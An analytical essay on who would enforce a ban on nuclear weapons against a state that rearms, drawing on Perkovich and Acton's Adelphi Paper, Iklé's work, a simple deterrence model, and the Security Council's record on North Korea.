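# Who would enforce a nuclear-weapon-free world against a state that rearms

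## The enforcement problem in a world without nuclear weapons

Nuclear abolition means that every state gives up its nuclear weapons under a binding ban and lets inspectors confirm it. The result is often called nuclear zero. Nine states would have to disarm: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Even if all nine accepted the ban, it could still fail later, because the knowledge of how to build a bomb would remain, along with many of the reactors and enrichment plants. Enforcement is what other states do after a state breaks the ban, to stop the breach, reverse it or keep the violator from gaining by it.

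Suppose the last arsenals are gone, and inspectors report that one state has been enriching uranium to weapons grade in an undeclared plant. Its government claims that the plant is civilian and that the missing declaration was a clerical mistake. Its allies want more evidence, its neighbours want protection, and two former nuclear powers begin to work out how quickly they could build warheads again. The treaty has long articles on what states had to dismantle and which sites inspectors may enter, but none on who must respond to a violation, by when, or with what.

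Specialists use "breakout" to mean a state's attempt to acquire nuclear weapons, secretly or openly, after it has accepted the ban. Noncompliance is broader, covering any breach of the rules, from an undeclared workshop to a finished warhead. The trigger is the finding or decision that starts enforcement. The case above certainly involves noncompliance and probably breakout, but it has no trigger.

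### What today's treaties provide

The current rules rest on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT). Under it, five states that already had nuclear weapons may keep them for the time being, and every other party promises never to acquire them. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal after inspectors found it in breach.

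The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the civilian nuclear industries of parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that do not have nuclear weapons, to keep material for power reactors out of bombs. If its board of governors concludes that a state has broken the inspection rules, it can cut off technical assistance and report the state to the United Nations Security Council, but it cannot order sanctions or the use of force.

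Enforcement falls to the fifteen-member UN Security Council, which under Chapter VII of the UN Charter can impose sanctions that bind every UN member or authorise military action. The United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France (the P5) are permanent members, and any one of them can veto such a decision. They are also the five states that may keep nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

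The NPT sets no penalty for a breach. In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, the American defence analyst Brad Roberts (2001) traced how arms-control treaties acquired ways to handle compliance disputes over four decades: conferences every five years to review the NPT, a standing US–Soviet commission for the missile agreements of 1972, and a permanent organisation in The Hague for the ban on chemical weapons. Most of these bodies are places to raise a complaint or investigate one. When they fail, the matter goes to the Security Council, which Roberts called the "court of last resort". The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans the weapons outright for its parties, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. It provides for negotiation and good offices in disputes between parties and sets no penalty for a breach.

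States tolerate this enforcement gap today partly because the great powers still have nuclear arsenals. If a state leaves the NPT and builds a bomb, five recognised nuclear powers can counterbalance or intimidate it. In a world without nuclear weapons, no state could do so immediately, and a few illegal warheads might matter far more than they do now.

### The Adelphi Paper and its critics

In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the nuclear policy specialists George Perkovich and James Acton devote a chapter to this gap. The International Institute for Strategic Studies published the study as Adelphi Paper 396. The British Foreign Office commissioned it in part, according to *Launch of Adelphi 396* by the disarmament think tank BASIC.

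The timing owed much to four American elder statesmen, George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn, who had called in the *Wall Street Journal* in January 2007, and again a year later, for renewed movement towards a world free of nuclear weapons. British ministers had taken up the call. Perkovich and Acton thought that much of this interest came from a practical worry: states without nuclear weapons were resisting stricter inspections because the states with them did so little to disarm, and nuclear power looked set to spread to new countries. Yet they noted that none of the recognised nuclear powers had a single employee working full time on how it might verifiably dismantle its whole arsenal.

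They assumed that states should try to disarm and asked how they could do so safely. The paper covers the political conditions for getting close to zero weapons, verification of the last steps, control of civilian nuclear industry, enforcement, and the capacity to rebuild that former nuclear powers would retain. They wanted to start a conversation between officials and experts from states with and without nuclear weapons, and they described the enforcement chapter as speculative.

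Perkovich and Acton argued that enforcement needs early attention because governments will not begin the changes that abolition requires unless they share a sense that the goal is realistic, and cannot show real commitment to a goal whose demands they have not understood. They rejected the common view that the problem would solve itself because states would either settle it while disarming or never agree to go to zero. Their argument is a good reason to think early about the last step, but it carries less weight against the more modest aim of keeping a few tens of weapons out of sight as a last resort. One reader of a draft suggested stopping there, since such a world would already be much less dangerous than the present one. Perkovich and Acton agreed that the difficulty of reaching zero should not hold up reductions. A world with a few tens of weapons would also largely avoid the enforcement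 problem described in the Adelphi Paper's fourth chapter, because someone would still have a deterrent when a new state broke the rules.

They were less patient with the objection that nobody can disinvent nuclear weapons. Nobody has disinvented the gas chambers of Nazi Germany or the chemicals that made a hole in the ozone layer either, they replied, yet the world has prohibited both. BASIC's account calls the comparison with gas chambers dubious, because nuclear weapons have political and defensive functions that gas chambers did not. The criticism is fair, and this difference makes enforcement harder, because a state under threat may have a reason to want the bomb back that no state has for wanting the banned chemicals back. Their reply still supports the narrower point that a ban can work while the knowledge survives, if others can detect cheating and stop it.

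In 2009 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, reprinted the paper with seventeen responses in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons: A Debate*, edited by Perkovich and Acton. The eighteen respondents came from thirteen countries and included Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico; Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of nuclear strategy; Pan Zhenqiang, a retired Chinese general; Jonathan Schell, the American author of a well-known plea for abolition; and Ian Hore-Lacy, who wrote from the standpoint of the nuclear industry. Some thought abolition a mistake, others thought the paper too lenient towards the nuclear powers, and several had their own answer to who should enforce a ban. Perkovich and Acton closed the volume with an essay on the main disagreements and did not defend their paper point by point.

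### Penalties, and the decision to use them

The chapter on enforcement centers on two tasks. The first is to devise punishments that deter states from breaking the ban and deny them the gains if they do. The second is to create a procedure for deciding to use those punishments that other states accept as legitimate and that is fast and firm enough to remove the threat. Perkovich and Acton complained that most writers on disarmament had concentrated on punishments and tacitly assumed that governments would apply them when needed.

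Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a secret programme, and the treaty threatens a complete trade embargo. If a violator sees only a 10 per cent chance that governments will agree on the embargo before its first warhead is ready, it will put its chance of being punished in time at 9 per cent. A harsher penalty would not raise that figure, and might lower it, because governments hesitate longer over drastic measures. Even perfect inspection would raise it only to 10 per cent, so any large increase has to come from convincing the violator that governments will agree in time.

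The requirements for a good procedure also conflict. A decision in which many states take part will look more legitimate but usually take longer. A small group can move quickly, but the accused state's friends will call it partial. According to Perkovich and Acton, any arrangement would have to give each of the eight states that acquired nuclear weapons without violating a treaty (all of today's nine except North Korea) confidence that enforcement would work in the circumstances it feared most. A state without that confidence would keep its last weapons.

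Their example of neglect is the Canberra Commission on the Elimination of Nuclear Weapons, which the Australian government set up in 1995 to work out a realistic programme for abolition. In their report of August 1996, the commissioners recognised that states must be confident that others will act on any violation they detect. They spent only one sentence of its roughly 120 pages on what that action should be, recommending that the Security Council "should continue its consideration of how it might address" violations of disarmament obligations. This left the matter with the Council, whose members were already disagreeing over how strictly to hold Iraq to its own disarmament.

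Perkovich and Acton thought supporters of a model convention to ban nuclear weapons had made a better case. These supporters had argued that a ban would last if the major powers judged it to be in their security interest and if the norm against acquiring the weapons grew stronger over time. Perkovich and Acton agreed, but thought this was not enough to persuade a country that now relies on an ally's nuclear protection. The argument describes conditions under which no state would want to cheat, but a government giving up its last weapons will also ask what happens if one does.

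The complaint fits the literature on disarmament better than the literature on arms control, where the question was almost fifty years old. In a RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had argued that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. His article "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, brought the point to a wider public, and its title became a catchphrase. A government considering cheating, he wrote, will go ahead if it believes it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Only its ability to absorb the reaction depends on how heavy the punishment is, because a violator that discourages or circumvents the reaction has prevented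 or evaded the punishment.

Iklé also assessed the possible reactions to a violation, and Roberts summarises his verdicts. He thought world opinion counted for little because people soon forget. Economic and political sanctions would have more effect on cautious violators than on reckless ones, and the injured country might let them lapse to protect some larger policy. Military measures could be restorative or punitive. Restorative measures would bring back the balance that existed before the treaty, for instance by resuming whatever the treaty had stopped. These deter badly because a violator gains if it goes undetected and is no worse off than before if it is caught, which Iklé called "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures would go further, with new military spending meant to leave the violator worse off than if it had kept its word. The law-abiding side would have to bear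 that expense and risk an arms race, and Iklé doubted that democracies would do so reliably.

Iklé's setting differed from nuclear zero in two ways. He was writing chiefly about a proposed ban on nuclear tests between two hostile blocs, so there was little doubt about which side a violation would injure and who would have to respond. Both blocs would also have kept their arsenals. Under a ban that binds every state, a violation in one region may leave most other parties unharmed. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the NPT had shown little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian members little interest in Iraq. The more states a treaty protects, the less obvious it is who should defend it. The Adelphi Paper therefore gives great weight to the decision procedure, which Iklé could largely take for granted.

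### Arms control at the end of 2026

Perkovich and Acton expected enforcement to be tested before the last weapons were eliminated. Each early step toward disarmament, such as stronger inspection rules and common action against states that broke them, would give the P5 a chance to show that they could make the Security Council work. Perkovich and Acton wrote that disarmament would stop if the P5 failed.

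Negotiated nuclear disarmament has stalled. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired in February 2026. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reported in November that Donald Trump wants a successor that includes China, and that Beijing is reluctant because its arsenal is much smaller. The conference that reviews the NPT every five years or so ended in May without agreement for the third time running, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), after four weeks in which the United States and Iran accused each other of breaking the law. Geo.tv's *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported that negotiators had already removed from the draft both the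 reference to Iran's "non-compliance" and the call for Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START.

Shultz told a conference in Oslo in February 2008 that few people in the early 1980s had foreseen the peaceful end of the Cold War, and that seemingly immovable obstacles to abolition might also give way. Relations among the great powers have since changed a great deal, mostly for the worse, which makes abolition more remote. The question of enforcement still matters, because the same powers would have to answer it for any other ban they wished to rely on.

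Enforcement could take five main forms. The Security Council could decide case by case, as it does now. An official finding of a violation could trigger sanctions without a further vote. The strongest states could guarantee the security of the others, or form a standing concert to act against violators. A coalition could use conventional force. Or the former nuclear powers could keep the means to rebuild their own weapons and rearm if another state did.

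Similar choices now face people who propose that the leading AI states stop developing the most capable AI systems, or hold development far below what is possible. One proposal for monitoring the use of AI chips, published in the security journal War on the Rocks, would have the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. It leaves open who would apply those consequences if the United States or China were in breach. Perkovich and Acton expected enforcement to be hardest against such states and their allies, and it is unclear whether any of the five designs would still work in that case.

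## From a detected violation to an effective response

Six things must happen to end a breach of the ban. Someone must detect the breach, and someone must attribute it to a government rather than to a rogue laboratory or a book-keeping mistake. Other governments must then judge how serious the breach is, decide on a response and carry it out. Finally, the response must make the violator close the plant or give up the warhead.

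The violator works to its own timetable all the while. Enforcement succeeds only if the six steps together take less time than the violator needs to finish a usable weapon:

*time to detect + attribute + judge + decide + act + take effect < time to a usable weapon*

Both sides count time from the breach. Suppose inspectors need one month to detect a secret programme and governments need thirty months for everything else. Inspectors who worked twice as fast would shorten the 31-month total by about two weeks.

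### How much time there is

Perkovich and Acton asked three things of an inspection system: a high chance of detecting a violation, a warning early enough to be useful, and evidence that convinces other governments. The IAEA's current targets leave little room for early warning. The agency aims to detect a diversion (the removal of nuclear material from a declared civilian stock) in roughly the time a state would need to turn that material into a weapon. It estimates this time at a month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the two usual bomb materials, and a year for the low-enriched uranium that fuels most power stations. Perkovich and Acton thought these figures might be large overestimates. Even if they are correct, an agency that only just met its target would detect the diversion at about the time the weapon was ready, leaving no time to respond.

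In practice the later steps have taken much longer than detection. The Security Council passed its first sanctions on Iran almost four and a half years after the world learned of its secret enrichment programme. Perkovich and Acton concluded that more frequent inspections would do little, because the delay comes from agreeing on a response and waiting for it to work. They expected the Council to move faster in a world without nuclear weapons, at least if a state had actually diverted material, though even a decision within days might come too late.

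In Perkovich and Acton's worst case, a state designs a weapon, makes all the non-nuclear parts, and masters the manufacture of the pit, the metal core of plutonium or uranium, before it diverts any material that inspectors are watching. It might then need only days or even hours to finish the weapon. China made its first pit in one day. Air strikes are about the fastest response available, but they would help only if the attackers could organise them in that time and knew where the workshop was. Perkovich and Acton doubted that the attackers would know the location.

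This case is so bad only because the preparations go unnoticed or nobody treats them as a breach. If the ban also covered weapon design and the manufacture of components, other states could begin responding months or years earlier. Perkovich and Acton suggested that the IAEA could look for such work, though it has little authority to do so today where no nuclear material is involved. They warned that the task would be expensive and contentious, since governments disagree about what counts as evidence of a weapons programme beyond certain components and a few activities.

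Governments could also gain more warning time by restricting civilian industry. The Acheson–Lilienthal Plan, a 1946 American proposal, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. If no state may run its own enrichment plant, finding one proves a violation, whatever the plant's purpose. But a government could still seize an internationally owned plant on its territory and use it to make bomb material.

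### From suspicion to proof

Inspectors may be unable to prove that a secret plant exists without entering it, and a government with something to hide will keep them out. Perkovich and Acton suspected that the Security Council might refuse to back a demand for access without stronger evidence than inspectors could gather from outside.

North Korea came close to this in 1992 and 1993. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) reconstructs the case in detail. North Korea had declared that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA carried out six inspections between May 1992 and February 1993, and its analysts used radioactive decay in samples to date the separation. They found three operations between 1989 and 1991. IAEA officials estimated the total at 7 to 14 kilograms, perhaps enough for one or two weapons. The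 agency asked to see two waste sites that would have settled the matter. North Korea refused, then refused a formal special inspection, and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's board found it in noncompliance in April and referred the case to the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply, but its members could not agree on stronger action, partly because of China's veto, and the United States took over the negotiations.

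Peh and Park argue that people wrongly cite this case as a failure of the NPT, because the treaty and the IAEA exposed the violation and gave other states a legal basis for acting, as they were designed to do. This is a fair defence of the inspectors, but it would do little to reassure a government deciding whether to scrap its last warheads. The inspectors were dating plutonium that North Korea had separated before they arrived. If North Korea already had a working bomb design, the IAEA's own one-month estimate implies that it could have built a weapon before the first inspection.

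Perkovich and Acton thought that inspections could not inspire enough confidence for abolition unless governments accepted a considerably lower standard of proof, such as the balance of probabilities instead of proof beyond reasonable doubt. This would save time but lead to more false accusations. In her chapter *Verification, Compliance, and Enforcement* in the 2009 Carnegie volume, Patricia Lewis pointed to the weapons that American and British intelligence believed Iraq was hiding in 2003. Inspectors on the ground reported something different, but governments preferred their secret sources. Lewis wanted intelligence to supplement inspections and open sources, with each kept independent of the others.

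Accusers have also lost credibility in the past. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using toxic "Yellow Rain" in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to persuade many of its allies. According to Roberts, many of them concluded that Washington could not be trusted to keep its evidence straight. He added that other governments sometimes find it easier to dispute American evidence than to accept it and commit to the penalties that would follow. States would therefore probably accept a lower standard of proof only if the evidence came from an international inspectorate, and many would insist on more proof than before if it came from a rival's intelligence service.

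### What counts as a violation

"Breakout" suggests a government that reveals a finished bomb and begins to make demands. Perkovich and Acton considered this one of the less likely kinds of cheating and described a range of others.

Inspectors might find that a state had secretly made polonium-210, which can help to start the chain reaction in a bomb, but find no sign that it was trying to make plutonium or enriched uranium. They might find an undeclared enrichment plant that had not yet made any weapons-grade material. A medium-sized power might build weapons to stop a larger power from intervening on its territory, or might claim that it never meant to finish them and only wanted to warn off an enemy and alarm other governments into helping. In the most extreme case, a leader might attack a neighbour and announce that he has nuclear weapons.

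The further along this range a case lies, the more easily governments can agree that it is serious, and the less time they have to act. An open threat would unite most of the world, but the state making it would already be armed. Detecting polonium would leave plenty of time to act, though governments would have little reason to hurry. Perkovich and Acton called early detection a mixed blessing because it leaves time to act but also gives the violator and its friends room to argue that nothing much has happened.

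To show how the argument might go, they adapted a list of possible disagreements from Bruce Larkin, who had written an encyclopaedia of nuclear disarmament, and added one of their own. The list has six entries, and all six would arise over the undeclared enrichment plant:

- **Whether the state was breaking out, or meant to.** Its government says that the plant would have made reactor fuel and that it was about to declare it.
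- **Whether the breach is serious enough to require enforcement.** Some governments see a bomb programme, and others see missing paperwork.
- **How urgent it is.** Estimates of the time to a bomb might run from two months to two years, depending on how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) the state has hidden elsewhere.
- **Whether the available means would work.** Bombing the plant would not destroy the skills of the people who built it, and an embargo might take years to hurt.
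- **How much enforcement matters beside other interests.** The state may be an ally, a customer or a supplier of oil.
- **Whether the enforcers want more than enforcement.** Some governments will think the proposed action unsound and also suspect the powers behind it of using it to extend their authority.

Better inspections could narrow the disagreements about intent, seriousness and urgency, but they would not weaken a government's loyalty to its ally. When the IAEA discovered that South Korea had carried out undeclared enrichment and reprocessing experiments, the United States lobbied other members of the agency's board to prevent a finding of noncompliance. It did so even though the evidence was not in serious doubt and it was among the states pressing hardest for action against other violators.

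### Why a few warheads threaten some states more than others

Governments also disagree because the same violation would endanger some far more than others. Perkovich and Acton regarded Israel as the most exposed of today's nuclear-armed states because it is so small that a handful of warheads could destroy it, and several of its adversaries are close by. They thought it mattered little whether Israeli fears of a surprise attack would be rational. Israel would keep its last weapons until it believed that the threat from its neighbours had greatly diminished, that enforcement would work, and that its intelligence services would give it enough warning to win a race to rebuild.

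Britain is larger, but London holds a significant share of its population and most of its political and financial institutions. A few weapons of modest yield could destroy the city, and many Britons would consider that the end of the country. Britain also lacks the conventional forces to be confident of destroying a few illegal missiles in a distant country or deterring their use. Perkovich and Acton said the same of French and Chinese forces.

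A small breakout would almost certainly not threaten the existence of the United States. It could do intolerable damage to most attackers with conventional weapons, and it could probably rebuild its nuclear arsenal without too much difficulty. Yet Perkovich and Acton did not expect Americans to be calm about a breakout, since no government would treat the loss of "only" one or two cities as a limited threat, and the United States might react in extreme ways. Russia and China would also probably demand limits on American conventional power before they disarmed, which would weaken the forces best able to stop a violator.

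Inspectors would probably discover a large programme before it produced many weapons. A small arsenal would not let its owner hold conquered territory for long, because other states would mobilise against it, with rebuilt nuclear weapons if necessary. Nuclear weapons have so far protected their owners from attack but been of little use for conquest. This is reasonable reassurance for the United States, which could survive the first attack and win the war that followed, but much less so for Israel, which might not survive that attack.

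The state best able to stop a violator may therefore have the least to fear from it, while the states with the most to fear would want a decision within days. Governments would disagree about how long they had to complete the six steps, because each would base its deadline on the weapon that worried it.

### When cheating pays

A simple model can show how detection and response combine to deter a violator. The numbers here are an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. Let *p* be the chance that others detect the breach, and *q* the chance that a detected breach meets an effective response in time. The chance that they stop the violator is then *p* × *q*. If they fail, the violator gains *G*. If they succeed, it loses *L*. On average, then, cheating brings it

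(1 − *pq*) × *G* − *pq* × *L*

The expected value of cheating is negative when *pq* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, the threshold is 10/40, or 0.25.

| Detection (*p*) | Response in time (*q*) | *pq* | Gain and loss | Threshold | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 10 and 30 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 10 and 30 | 0.25 | Yes |
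| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 10 and 30 | 0.25 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 10 and 5 | 0.67 | Yes |

A modest improvement in the response, from 0.2 to 0.3, deters where perfect detection does not.

The last row describes a violator too strong for others to hurt much, such as a great power with a large economy and few vulnerable allies. Because it loses only 5 if others stop it, the threshold rises to 0.67. With detection at 0.9, an effective response would have to follow about three in four detected violations.

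A frightened state poses a similar difficulty. If a medium-sized power believes that only a bomb will save it from invasion, its gain from cheating might be 40, and with a loss of 30 the threshold is 0.57. Governments could lower the threshold by protecting the state from invasion, which would reduce that gain.

For the merely restorative measures that Iklé criticised, *L* is zero and the threshold is 1. Since *pq* can never exceed 1, these measures cannot make the expected value of cheating negative. Heavier penalties lower the threshold, but the hesitation they cause can cancel this effect. If the loss doubles to 60, the threshold falls to about 0.14. If *q* also halves, from 0.3 to 0.15, *pq* falls to 0.135, which is below the threshold, so cheating again has a positive expected value.

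Real leaders do not calculate like this, and they may misjudge all of these quantities. Deterrence depends on the response they expect, which may be weaker or stronger than the one they would face.

### Whether enforcement matters more than verification

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification* (2010), a short version of their closing essay, Perkovich and Acton argued that enforcement is harder and more important than verification. They reasoned that verification cannot be perfect and that, even if it were, someone would still have to deter or defeat a state that cheated.

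The model supports them only if enforcement is weaker than detection. Because it multiplies *p* by *q*, the same increase does more good when applied to the smaller one. With detection at 0.9 and response at 0.2, raising detection by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the product, and raising response by 0.1 adds 0.09. If the two figures were reversed, improving inspections would do more good.

Lewis wrote that, with the notable exception of Iraq in 1991, verification had so far proved more robust than enforcement, and she cited Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria as examples of inconsistent enforcement. She was criticizing Perkovich and Acton's suggestion that stronger enforcement could make up for imperfect verification, which she said missed the lesson of history. They answered that her point confirmed their view of enforcement as the major challenge, and accepted that they might have made verification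 look like a bigger obstacle than it was. The two sides were closer than the exchange suggests. Stronger enforcement could compensate for weaker inspections in principle, but governments have found enforcement the hardest part to provide.

There is some evidence that detection works well. Perkovich and Acton found no case since the wartime Manhattan Project in which a state built and ran a significant secret plant for bomb material without arousing the strong suspicions of a country with advanced intelligence services. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all aroused such suspicions and went on to build weapons. This is weaker evidence of failed enforcement than it seems, because Israel and Pakistan were outside the NPT and there was no treaty obligation to enforce against them. The evidence for detection is also limited, because strong suspicion is not proof and a secret plant that nobody noticed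 would not appear in the record. Peh and Park note that the failure to detect Iraq's weapons programme before 1991 badly damaged confidence in inspections.

The model leaves out Lewis's best argument. She wrote that without impartial evidence "there can be no chance of enforcement", which means that *q*, the chance of a timely response, depends partly on how good the inspections are. An early warning gives governments more time, and evidence from a source they trust leaves them less to argue about. Peh and Park similarly argue that inspectors reduce the burden of acting against a violator by identifying it. Suppose that better inspections raise detection only from 0.9 to 0.95, but that earlier and more convincing evidence also raises *q* from 0.2 to 0.3. The product rises from 0.18 to 0.285, which is enough to deter the violator with a gain of 10 and a loss of 30. Almost all of the improvement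 comes from the rise in *q*.

Perkovich and Acton were right that enforcement is the weaker link, but wrong if they meant that governments can strengthen it separately. Inspectors can supply time and evidence, but they cannot make a government punish its ally. When a violation involves an ally or a great power, the chance of a timely response may stay low however good the evidence is.

Governments have still put most of their effort into inspections. Perkovich and Acton observed that nuclear-armed states have been willing to commission studies of verification but have resisted asking officials to work on the political questions. They guessed that modern states find technical problems more comfortable. Sixteen years after the Carnegie volume, *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition* (Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida 2025) made much the same complaint, even about moderates who accept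 abolition as a distant goal. It quoted Sam Nunn, who said the issues still to be settled included how to ensure that nobody remakes nuclear weapons in a crisis.

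## The Security Council and the veto

Suppose inspectors find an undeclared enrichment plant and most governments accept the evidence. No government has a veto at the IAEA, but once the case reaches the Security Council, each of the five permanent members can veto any decision that could hurt the violator.

### How a case reaches a vote

The inspectors report to the IAEA's director general, who takes the matter to the 35-state board of governors. The board decides by majority. If it finds a state in "non-compliance", it must report that state to the Security Council and the General Assembly, according to *UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Mutalov, 2025), but its members can soften the verdict by leaving that word out. The board did this in February 1993, when it had strong evidence against North Korea but did not want to escalate the dispute.

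Getting the case on to the Council's agenda is easy too, because it is a procedural matter, which any nine of the fifteen members can decide under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter. Decisions on substance require nine votes in favour and the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. The Council has long allowed a permanent member to abstain without blocking a decision, so in practice only a vote against counts as a veto.

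The Council would then have up to three substantive decisions to make. Under Article 39 it would determine that the plant, or the government's conduct over it, is a threat to the peace, which opens the way to binding measures. Under Article 41 it could order every UN member to apply measures short of force, from a ban on selling centrifuge parts to a complete halt in trade, transport and communications. If it thought these measures inadequate, it could turn to military action under Article 42.

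The UN's founders intended member states to commit troops to the Council through agreements under Article 43, but no state has ever signed one. The Council therefore authorises willing states to fight, and an authorisation does not oblige any state to do so.

| Stage | Who decides | Votes needed | Can one permanent member stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding of noncompliance | IAEA board | Majority of those voting | No |
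| Place on the agenda | Security Council | Any nine of fifteen | No |
| Threat to the peace (Article 39) | Security Council | Nine, with no permanent member against | Yes |
| Sanctions (Article 41) | Security Council | Nine, with no permanent member against | Yes |
| Military action (Article 42) | Security Council | Nine, with no permanent member against | Yes |

A permanent member often gets its way without casting a veto, so a list of vetoes understates the power of the veto. Diplomats negotiate a draft before the vote, and a government that expects a veto will usually weaken its text until the threat goes away, or drop it.

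A treaty could make it easier for the Council to find a threat to the peace under Article 39. Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal* (2005), cite a precedent from 1992, when the leaders of the Council's members declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was a threat to international peace and security. The parties to a nuclear ban could agree in advance that any breakout is such a threat, but they could not bind Council members' later votes.

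The UN Charter lets a permanent member vote on sanctions or force against itself. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement. If Russia, China or the United States rearmed, it could therefore veto any such measure.

### The record on North Korea

North Korea's case has lasted more than thirty years and gone through every stage except military action. On 1 April 1993 the IAEA's board found the country in noncompliance by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against. A week later the Council expressed concern. On 11 May it adopted Resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

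In 1993, Resolution 825 "called upon" North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the NPT and to honour its obligations. According to Mutalov, UN members must carry out what the Council "decides", but they generally treat "calls upon" and "urges" as requests. Bunn and Rhinelander write that four of the five permanent members and most of the elected ones seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and not build weapons, but China refused to go that far. No member vetoed the resolution, but it did not order North Korea to do anything.

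North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 it made a deal with the United States that froze its plutonium production for most of a decade. When the deal collapsed, North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving. It claimed that it had given 89 days of the required three months' notice in 1993 and needed to give only one more. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Council again in February, by 31 votes to none. Council members expressed concern and promised to follow developments. China wanted talks and later hosted them. Bunn and Rhinelander wrote that the Council "did nothing", although they thought it had ample power to delay the withdrawal or attach conditions to it.

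The Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea had shown that it had a bomb. After North Korea tested missiles in July 2006, Russia and China insisted on leaving Chapter VII out of the resolution because they feared that the United States would use it to justify acting alone. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October. Five days later, thirteen and a half years after the finding of noncompliance, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which banned major arms sales and luxury goods and set up a committee to supervise the sanctions. This record closely fits Perkovich and Acton's expectation that governments would agree most easily when they had the least time left.

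Even then, the Council limited itself to Article 41. The United States and its partners would not have got Chinese or Russian votes for a text that hinted at force.

The sanctions grew until the end of 2017. The Council unanimously adopted all ten resolutions counted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *China and Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea*. The last few went far beyond weapons. The Council first capped and then banned exports of North Korean coal, which had brought in about $1.2 billion in 2016, or 40 per cent of the country's export revenue. It limited refined oil imports to 500,000 barrels a year. It also ordered governments to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. According to Mutalov's figures for 2017, about 50,000 of these workers were in China and 30,000 in Russia.

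North Korea tested five more nuclear devices over these years. Sanctions may have slowed the programme and made it more expensive, but they started after the country had left the treaty and tested. China and Russia, its neighbours and main trading partners, were among the states that had to apply them. Mutalov reports that neither seriously tried to send North Korean workers home, and that by one count in 2019 oil imports had reached seven times the limit.

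The Council's agreement on new sanctions against North Korea ended in 2022. In 2017 all fifteen members had voted for Resolution 2397, the last of the series, which declared that the Council "will take action" to cut oil supplies further if North Korea launched another missile of intercontinental range. North Korea did so in 2022, when it carried out about 90 missile tests, and the United States proposed the cut. On 26 May thirteen members voted for it, but China and Russia vetoed it, calling it counterproductive and inhumane, as the UN's press service recorded in *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime*. They wanted the Council to ease some sanctions instead. DW's *China, Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022) described the vote as the Council's first split since it began punishing North Korea in 2006. The 2017 promise had no force of its own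 because keeping it required a new vote.

Russia went further on 28 March 2024, when it vetoed the annual renewal of the mandate for the panel of experts that had monitored compliance with the sanctions since 2009. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April. It had been collecting evidence of Russia's dealings with North Korea, which was by then supplying ammunition for the war in Ukraine. Mutalov suggests that Moscow saw the panel as a body gathering evidence against Russia.

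The sanctions themselves remained in force, since they have no expiry date and the United States, Britain or France could veto any attempt to lift them. China and Russia have asked for time limits on them for this reason. A veto leaves the default outcome in place, so a deadlock preserves an embargo with no end date but ends an inspection panel that needs annual renewal. Snapback, the procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran for restoring old sanctions, used the same principle.

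Eleven states, including the United States, South Korea, Japan and several European countries, set up their own monitoring team outside the UN in October 2024. Its first report, in May 2025, described North Korean shipments of millions of artillery rounds and at least 100 ballistic missiles to Russia. Mutalov sees such groups as a second-best solution. They have no UN mandate, they leave most countries out of the drafting, and they rely on their members' intelligence services. The deadlock in the Council lasted through 2025. In November 2025, China published a white paper on arms control that left out its earlier support for a Korean peninsula free of nuclear weapons.

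Russia and China might behave differently in a world without nuclear weapons, where a neighbour with a dozen warheads would threaten them too. Their votes between 2006 and 2017 give this reasonable hope some support. But a ban on nuclear weapons would not remove the other interests that can lead a permanent member to tolerate a nuclear programme. Russia changed its position in 2024 because it needed North Korean shells, not because it had become less worried about nuclear weapons. Perkovich and Acton cited the Bush administration's nuclear deal with India as an earlier case of putting other interests first.

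### Why the Council would probably keep the job

Perkovich and Acton nevertheless found it hard to imagine any other body enforcing a ban. Five of the eight states whose consent they thought necessary are the Council's permanent members. They argued that these five would give up their weapons only on terms acceptable to them all. If even one insisted on leaving enforcement to the Council, where it has a veto, the others could not force it to accept a different body.

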